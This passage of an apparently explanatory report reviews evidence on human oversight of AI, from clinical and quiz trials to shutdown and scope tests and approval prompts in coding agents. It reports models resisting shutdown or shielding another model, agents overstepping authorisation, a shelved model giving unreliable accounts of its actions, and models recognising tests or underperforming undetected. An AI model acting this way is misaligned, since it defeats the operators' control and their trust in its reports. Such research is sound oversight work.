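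Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both. People alone identified 81% of bird pictures correctly, and with the AI they reached 90%. When classifying hotel reviews as genuine or fake, people alone were right 55% of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. If people and AI had erred independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The crews therefore used nearly all of their combined knowledge on the birds but failed to use a good deal of it on the reviews.

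The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so this difference can't be due to the AI making fewer errors on one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. It also implies that an operator gets worse at choosing when to overrule the machine as it becomes more capable than she is.

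The loss shows that people still had real authority and that using it lowered their scores. If the operator approves everything, the crew scores exactly what its machine scores alone, so its g against a stronger machine is zero. A g of −0.54 means that people were still overruling the AI or ignoring it, on balance in the wrong cases. A crew's score can also rise because the operator has stopped deciding, so a rise in accuracy is no evidence that her authority is intact.

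Crews did worse on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a fraud desk operator does (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing a text, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), but it comes from only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Results varied greatly between experiments, and these factors explain only part of the variation.

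More recent reviews of health care found much the same. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians using a language model did not consistently do better than the model alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which crews did better than either partner alone less often than expected.

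### Doctors with language models

The newer trials mostly give physicians a language model and a set of written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. Those who could consult the model scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

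Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave the same cases to 70 physicians but changed how the model worked with them. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two disagreed, and criticise both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first. The AI alone scored 87%. The trial was too small to reliably separate the three scores involving AI.

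*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* tested a newer model that outperformed people by a wider margin. The 97 participants, three quarters of them kidney specialists, had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%.

The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between person and machine each crew covered.

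| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 80% |
| Diagnosis, 2024 trial | 74% | 90% | 76% | about 10% |
| Diagnosis, AI first | 75% | 87% | 85% | about 80% |
| Diagnosis, AI second | 75% | 87% | 82% | about 60% |
| Kidney cases | 37% | 77% | 58% | about 50% |

The three middle rows come from the same cases and similar models, which suggests that how a crew works together matters a great deal. But part of the improvement may have come from differences between the physicians. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), the trial's preprint, reports that 32% of participants in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% of its own participants.

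A doctor who copied the AI's answers would close the whole gap, so the last column doesn't measure good judgment either. The changes in individual cases are more informative. When physicians revised their final diagnosis and next steps after seeing the AI's second opinion, their score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The revisions helped overall, but in those 12 cases the physicians gave up a better answer.

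Even where the gap in the table is widest, people still had something to contribute, since the kidney specialists and their colleagues had the right diagnosis on their lists in more than a third of cases without help. None of these trials pairs people with a machine whose work they can't follow. Such a trial would be hard to run because somebody has to mark the answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, only the final diagnosis had a fixed correct answer, and physicians graded the rest using their expert judgment. If a machine proposed a better next step but the graders couldn't see why it was better, they would mark it down and give credit to a doctor who wrongly overruled it.

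### When the machine is wrong

These scores mostly reflect cases in which the AI was right. To learn whether an operator works as a safeguard, researchers have to test her on cases in which the AI is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues wrote a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms and told 27 radiologists that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%, so even they were wrong on more than half of the mammograms where they needed to overrule the machine.

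Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, lowered an AI's accuracy while people were using it. Their 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as a further sign of a malfunction.

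The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the same kind of recordings unaided. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants agreed with it every time they were wrong, which was 42% of the time.

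Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though when the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have played a part. The decline was steep, but a fault on a real fraud desk would probably be subtler than a machine that is wrong ten times out of ten, and the operator would have other things to do.

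In other experiments, people gave the machine too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar's group at Harvard gave AI help to 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy, yet the help did not make them more accurate on average, because they relied on it less than they should have. The same person can give the machine too much weight in some cases and too little in others, because people often can't tell good advice from bad.

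Cardiologists did better in a trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. They found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the responses of a language model called AMIE, and their assessments made with the model contained fewer errors overall than those made without it. The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out anything they missed. Many of the fabrications were also easy to catch. In one, the model claimed that a heart scan showed a feature that the scan report didn't mention, which a doctor could check by reading the report.

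These results probably differ in large part because some answers are easier to check than others. A radiologist who doubts a suggested category has no document to look it up in and can only compare the machine's reading with her own. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that holds generally, a growing capability gap would make operators more likely to accept the machine's output even if nothing else changed, because more of its work would be hard to check.

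The errors in these experiments were also either planted by researchers or made by the model by accident, whereas a machine with aims of its own could choose to mislead people where they were least able to check. The closest these trials come to that is a consistent bias. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations did not fix the problem. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, biased answers removed much of the benefit that physicians got from a model. But a fixed bias doesn't adapt to what people notice, so neither result shows how an operator would fare against a machine that was trying to deceive her.

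### A quiz with two machines on each team

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied people who cared about winning. They ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and drafted AI systems as teammates. On some questions, each team conferred and recorded a guess, then saw its two AIs' answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score, before giving a final answer.

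The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first guesses and 59.4% for an AI picked at random from the pair. Someone who always knew which AI to believe would have reached only 77.6% by copying. Yet only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI answers, a rate that would look like an erosion of human authority in a fraud desk's log.

The difference between the two AI figures implies that exactly one of the two AIs was right on about 36% of the questions. The AIs disagreed on those questions, so the players couldn't simply follow them. The players rarely came up with a third answer, but they chose well between the two. A low rate of overruling therefore proves little about an operator who sees several competing recommendations, though it is more worrying when the operator sees only one recommendation from one system.

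The second AI could also mislead the players. When one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one, the players failed to switch 64.5% of the time. They switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in under 2% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when both AIs agreed on the wrong answer.

On other questions, the AIs could buzz in and answer on their own, and a wrong answer lost the team points. Players could only control an AI by muting it, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. This is close to taking authority back from a machine that already has it, and the players did it fairly well. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have if they had left their AIs on. But 73% of the mutings came after the best moment, when the AI had often already lost the team points.

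Two features of the tournament favoured the people, and a fraud desk late in the working day would have neither. First, the question writers tried to write questions on which people and AIs had different strengths, and the AIs, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right on only 30% to 80% of them. Second, the players were volunteers competing in something they loved, and they had teammates to argue with.

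### Judging first, and keeping judgments apart

Two of the trials here tried to counter automation bias by making the operator commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and it didn't work in either. Physicians in the Everett trial scored three points lower when they answered first, a difference that could be chance, and did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that answering before seeing the AI's answer would help people catch a failing AI. In the last block, however, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time. The researchers think a loss of confidence explains the difference. Among participants who answered first, unaided accuracy held steady through all four blocks, but confidence in those unaided answers fell, and it fell sooner than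 trust in the AI did. When the AI contradicted them, they apparently concluded that they were the ones getting worse. If so, answering first doesn't protect operators who have lost confidence in their own answers.

When the person answers first, their answer can also bias the machine's. In the Everett trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, in a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen a physician's answer. The second opinion therefore partly repeated the first, and an operator would take the agreement as confirmation, which the quiz players found hard to resist.

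The tie-breaking scheme that Berger and colleagues propose avoids both problems because nobody in it sees anyone else's answer. It helped the weakest third of decision-makers most, by 8 percentage points more than ordinary AI advice, compared with 1.9 for the strongest third. The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right, where the tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, far less often than people who received direct advice.

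That is a good exchange for a bank that wants the highest accuracy, since the AI is usually right. A bank that keeps operators to catch the rare disaster should be more careful, because the scheme was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice on the cases where the AI had failed. Under the scheme, nobody overrules anybody. Each person votes without knowing what the machine recommended, and the rule for counting votes determines the outcome. Every decision still comes from human votes, but no single person has final authority as an operator does.

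### Feedback, and help with the checking

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice beforehand.

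Crews tended to do better with feedback. Compared with the better partner, g was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when people also got explanations. Crews given explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31), while those given both tended to do better than it (0.30). People may believe explanations whether or not they are sound, and learn from feedback which ones to believe. But no experiment in the set randomly assigned people to get feedback or go without it, so the studies with feedback may have had easier tasks or been better designed in other ways. The 0.30 figure also rests on just 24 of the 370 results.

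The quiz tournament supports the idea. Players heard the right answer after every question, and within a few hours of play they went from picking the correct AI in 27.1% of cases when the two disagreed to picking it in 75.0%. A bank could give similar feedback on missed thefts, but it would have more trouble doing so for wrongly held payments that a customer never disputes.

Some safety researchers want to use AI to strengthen the human checker, either by giving her an assistant or by dividing the cases between her and the machine according to who judges them better. GPT-4 gave physicians this kind of assistance in the Everett trial by producing criticism and comparison, and they scored well with it. However, in 10% of the cases where the AI went second, it left out the joint analysis it was supposed to display.

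How an assistant presents its help seems to matter. In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues from the question, which players could check for themselves, made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Features that were weaker signs of a correct answer, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question, also swayed them. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning and a grasp of the question predicted correct answers better, but these weren't what persuaded the players. Bokov and colleagues cite another study in which explanations containing errors still made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw.

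An assistant therefore helps the operator more by pointing her to evidence she can examine than by giving her a second opinion she has to take on trust. On the fraud desk, "the customer has paid this merchant four times since March" is useful because she can look at the four payments. If the assistant says "this payment is 97% likely to be legitimate", she has to trust that just as she would the original recommendation. She still needs the time and knowledge to examine the evidence, and she doesn't see what the assistant leaves out.

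*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes Rajpurkar's proposal to divide cases between the AI and clinicians. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This would save a great deal of human attention for the cases that need it. It would also give the AI authority over the cases it is confident about, and no clinician would be reviewing those cases to catch its mistakes.

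### What long use does to the operator

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job removes the practice that keeps its operators skilled. They mostly watch the machine, but they have to take over when something goes wrong, which is likely to be when the work is hardest. A better machine fails less often, so its operators have had less practice when it does fail.

The evidence people now cite most often comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for growths that could turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after clinics introduced an AI system. Doctors found such growths less often in the later examinations. Berger and colleagues cite the study and Bainbridge's paper when they warn that AI advice may erode the skills of the people who receive it.

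Bainbridge's argument predicts this result, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause, because the patients or the workload may also have changed. A lower detection rate also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or had only got used to the machine looking for polyps, a habit they might unlearn in a week. Colonoscopies with AI do reveal more polyps than conventional ones, according to an analysis of 43 clinical trials reported in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*. A clinic could therefore benefit from the system while using it and still end up with doctors who are less able to tell when it has missed something.

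How much this matters for final authority depends on whether skill at the task helps people overrule the machine. It seemed to in the mammogram experiment, where the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced. But experience made no difference to the results in the heart sound experiment, and the best quiz teams were not the best at using AI. Skill at the task may be necessary but not sufficient for catching the machine's errors.

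In the haematology study, the model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. If overseeing the machine requires expertise, this is a problem for organisations, because the beginners who gain most from the machine today still have to acquire the judgment to oversee it.

These experiments are too short to show whether people stay able to overrule the machine after years of working with it. A typical study has 30 cases, which a fraud desk operator gets through in six minutes, and nobody has tested operators in their third year. Even so, participants in the heart-sound trial lost confidence in their own hearing within 40 recordings, before they could have lost any skill. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making people judge cases independently may help preserve their skills, although it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in their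 trial.

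## Tests of AI systems: whether they stop and stay within limits when told

In most of these experiments the machine only gave advice, so people could always ignore it. An AI agent that acts by itself also has to obey orders. Researchers test this by giving a model a task, adding an order or a limit that interferes with it, and counting how often the model complies.

### The shutdown experiments of 2025

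The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model was warned that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

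At that point the models had been told to finish the problems but had been told nothing about shutdown. When Palisade told them to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction said to comply even if the shutdown interrupted the task. It fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

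Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives different figures, with stricter wording raising Grok 4's shutdown resistance rate from 93% to 97%. The two accounts may describe different versions of the prompt, but either way, the rate can't be given as a single number.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, ran a similar test on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even if the model looked around briefly and then complied.

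| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clearest wording, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs. That wording told the models to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently as a way of complying. The team concluded that it had been unclear to the models which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a drive to survive.

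The team didn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. Even in this one setting, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, left open whether resistance would return if the task became more pressing while the instructions stayed clear.

Some safety researchers answer that the DeepMind explanation only restates the old worry that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. They argue that an explicit instruction can fix that one behaviour, but many other unwanted actions also help with tasks, and nobody can list them all. Defenders of the explanation reply that one general instruction, such as never to do anything the developers would disapprove of if they knew about it, might cover them all. They also see a large difference between a model that takes its goal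 from the prompt and one that carries its own goal from job to job. The disagreement is partly about whether such instructions will keep working as developers train models on longer tasks, which the 2025 experiments can't settle.

Thorstad adds that Palisade tested one task, with nothing harmful at stake, and that most of the resistance despite clear orders came from one of the thirteen models. He reads most of the other results as possible evidence against widespread resistance.

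A later experiment is harder to explain as a model trying to complete its task. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether a model would let another model be shut down. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. Google DeepMind researchers had found that sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, but Dawn Song, of the Berkeley team, told Fortune that her prompts contained no such language. The model may have been imitating loyalty as people write about it, so the result doesn't establish that it wanted anything for itself.

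### What a failure can mean

Suppose the fraud desk operator tells the system to stop holding payments to a certain shop, and an hour later it is still holding twelve. It may have interpreted the order as covering only new payments. It may have understood her correctly but kept holding the payments because its main instruction is to prevent fraud. Or it may have an aim of its own that her order would interfere with. The log would list the same twelve held payments in all three cases, so the operator couldn't tell from that list which explanation was right.

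If the system misunderstood, the bank should write clearer orders and have the system repeat back what it is about to do. If it was pursuing the task, the developer has to train it to rank her order above the task, and the bank can require approval for the actions that matter most. Clearer wording may help here too, as it did with Gemini. But if the system has an aim of its own, clearer wording won't protect the bank, because the system may comply only while doing so serves that aim. The bank then has to rely on outside switches and access limits, and it probably shouldn't be using the system at all.

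Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time, as the DeepMind team did. If a system complies more often when the wording is clearer, that suggests misunderstanding or unclear priorities. If resistance disappears once the task is finished, the task was probably causing it. Resistance that continued despite both changes would be much better evidence of an independent aim.

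### Staying within scope

Agents are rarely ordered to shut down in ordinary work. More often, they have to stay within what the user asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped. In one, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. The agent could always finish the task without overstepping, and it could consult a simulated user who refused any proposal that went too far.

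Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. They overstepped about as often when the action did direct harm (17.9%) as when it didn't (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. Ordinary pressures in the task led them to overstep more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

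Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, the surrounding software and the type of work, but cautious agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay in scope. The 14.0% includes agents that asked about something other than the overstepping action, so it doesn't measure how often agents disobey a refusal.

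Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found much higher rates in tasks designed to tempt. Each of their 648 tasks offers an unauthorised shortcut beside a slower permitted route. Thirteen models took part, and the whole study covers 25,207 runs. A selection shows the pattern:

| Model | Completes the task | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% |
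| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 17% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 83% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 92% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 93% | 61% |

Overstepping was mostly avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the tasks without overstepping in at least one run. But the rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models overstepped in at least two of eight attempts. One of those trial models, Qwen3.6 35B, has the highest rate in the table. A person who checked 20 of the tasks found that only 70% of them could be completed by permitted means.

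A low overstepping rate can also mean that a model does very little. Llama 4 Maverick rarely oversteps, but it also rarely finishes. When the researchers put Qwen3.6 35B into software that separates planning from execution, its overstepping fell from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs where it stayed in bounds fell from 94% to 23%. An operator needs both figures to judge a system. *ShellBench*, a benchmark released in late November, also combines them. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that were otherwise correct, or about one in ten.

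### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

Developers publish their own test results in the system cards that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, citing the card, reports that Astra never tried to get around the review safeguard in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while Sol did so at a rate of 5%.

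The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a less reassuring result on 28 September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which came from ordinary coding rather than cyber tests. A model can respect limits better in its daily work and still break them more often in areas where its skills have grown a lot.

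AISI also had trouble with its own tests in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and some involved GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the attempts failed and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. SecurityBrief UK reports AISI's explanation that the agent was persistently pursuing the objective it had been given. On that account, it may have misunderstood where the test ended.

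The clearest case of a test changing a decision came the same September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. It had planned to release the model in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model could carry on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and was less reliable at explaining what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision and gave no new date.

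Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and communicating its actions. It had improved on "model laziness", or giving up before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within scope. This is plausible, because a model trained to keep going can treat a missing permission like any other obstacle. The inaccurate reports may matter even more to an operator who reviews work afterwards, because she relies on them to find out that the system overstepped. The press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

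All of these rates describe agents whose behaviour testers could observe, and mostly agents working alone. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that organisations should hold "stand-down drills" with teams of agents, checking that no agent can still reach any system after the order to stop. It cites OpenAI's July tests, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately joined an attack on the Hugging Face platform. Such a drill checks the access controls as well as the model, and an operator depends on both.

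### When a model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested may comply for that reason alone. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found signs of such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, as Forkast reports. (Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts.)

Suppose a model always complies when it recognises a test. Let a be the share of test runs it recognises and d the failure rate that the testers observe. Its failure rate when it doesn't recognise the test is then:

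d / (1 − a)

With a measured failure rate of 1% and recognition in 41% of runs, the implied failure rate when the model is unobserved is 1.7%, which is worse but not alarming. If the model actually recognises 95% of the tests, the implied rate is 20%. Even a perfect score is weaker evidence at 95% recognition. Of 1,000 runs without a failure, only 50 are evidence of how the model behaves unobserved, and they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

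What these tests show depends on whether the model recognises that it is being tested, which is hard to measure. OpenAI checks models' written reasoning for a related habit, thinking about how graders or monitors will judge the work. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

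A bad result can also look worse than it is when a model suspects it is being tested. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. A model that mistakes an order for part of a puzzle might obey the same order in real use, such as at a bank. It might also mistake a real order for a test, which is why the uncertainty in the AISI incident is worrying.

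### Whether more capable machines comply less

In the game-theoretic models, a machine with more information about what its operator wants has less reason to wait for her. The results from Cao and colleagues don't clearly confirm this. The models that completed more tasks also overstepped more, but each opportunity to overstep appears only after a correct step, so a weak model that gets stuck meets fewer of them. Among the models that completed at least 90% of the tasks, overstepping ranged from 43% to 61%, and the largest Qwen model had the lowest rate. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between completion and overstepping across their 24 set-ups.

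The way the agents overstepped doesn't fit the theory well either. In the Cao study, they most commonly collected more data than the task allowed. The machine in the off-switch game bypasses the operator because it is already confident about what she wants, whereas these agents were mostly looking for more information.

None of these tests varies the capability gap directly. Cao and colleagues compare models that also differ in design and training. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but kept to its scope less well, while GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Sol and, in OpenAI's tests, did better. Zhang and colleagues come closest by running the same models on the same tasks at two levels of reasoning effort. The models overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But thinking for longer doesn't give a model facts that its user lacks, and the simulated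 user followed the same script throughout.

A direct test would keep the model, the task and the order fixed and vary what the operator and the system know. The fraud system might receive the same order to release a payment from an operator who has just spoken to the customer and from one who has not opened the file. Researchers would also vary how much of the customer's history the system can see. If the system complied less often as its knowledge advantage over the operator grew, its deference would depend on that gap, as the theory predicts. If it complied at the same rate throughout, it would be treating the order more like a fixed rule.

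## Records of software work: what happens to human approval of AI agents

An AI agent that always waits for permission protects its operator only if she looks at what she is approving. The best records of whether people look come from software development, where coding agents edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. The companies that sell these agents can log every request for permission and every answer.

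The main safeguard in these tools is the *permission prompt*. If an agent fixing a failing test needs to install a package, for example, it shows the developer the command and waits for her to allow or refuse it. This is approval before action applied to single steps, and a long session can produce hundreds of prompts. She can also write a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, or turn prompts off altogether.

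### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), an article about the company's coding agent, describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each command, and it blocked 937 (89%).

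The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other two combinations follow from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

A person would have added very little as a second check. People refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so running a command only if both the classifier and a person approved it would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

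Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habit or fatigue, which the economic models leave out, probably played a part. Some of the drop may come from differences between testers, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Even early on, about five in six testers missed the command, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough.

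Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people let it run for longer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer who could lose a month of her own work has more reason to read what she approves. But the testers knew someone was watching them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 may have refused without recognising the danger.

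People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending about eight seconds on each decision. The prompts described every action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. But the session was short, and 7 of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in real coding, which makes them easier to miss.

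Another 35 participants in the same study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked only about 40% of the overreach. For 114 of their 140 rules, they chose "ask me", and when the assistant did ask, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. This is discouraging for the proposal by Baum and colleagues that people exercise authority mainly by setting rules in advance. Most of these people put the decision off, then made it less strictly than those who had written no rules. (The comparison is not fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone.)

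### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That figure alone doesn't prove inattention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which doesn't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it sees, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

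Many people take steps to avoid approval prompts. By June, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% with a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI also found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command that begins with "python".

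Independent surveys suggest the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Far more people said they read carefully than the 13.6% of testers who stopped the planted command. The two groups are different, but people probably also overestimate how carefully they read, and someone can read a command carefully without understanding what it does.

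Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to be much more careful with approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest it was 67%, a difference that could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). Heavier use of agents did not explain this difference in the survey, but people who already take such risks may also notice more incidents.

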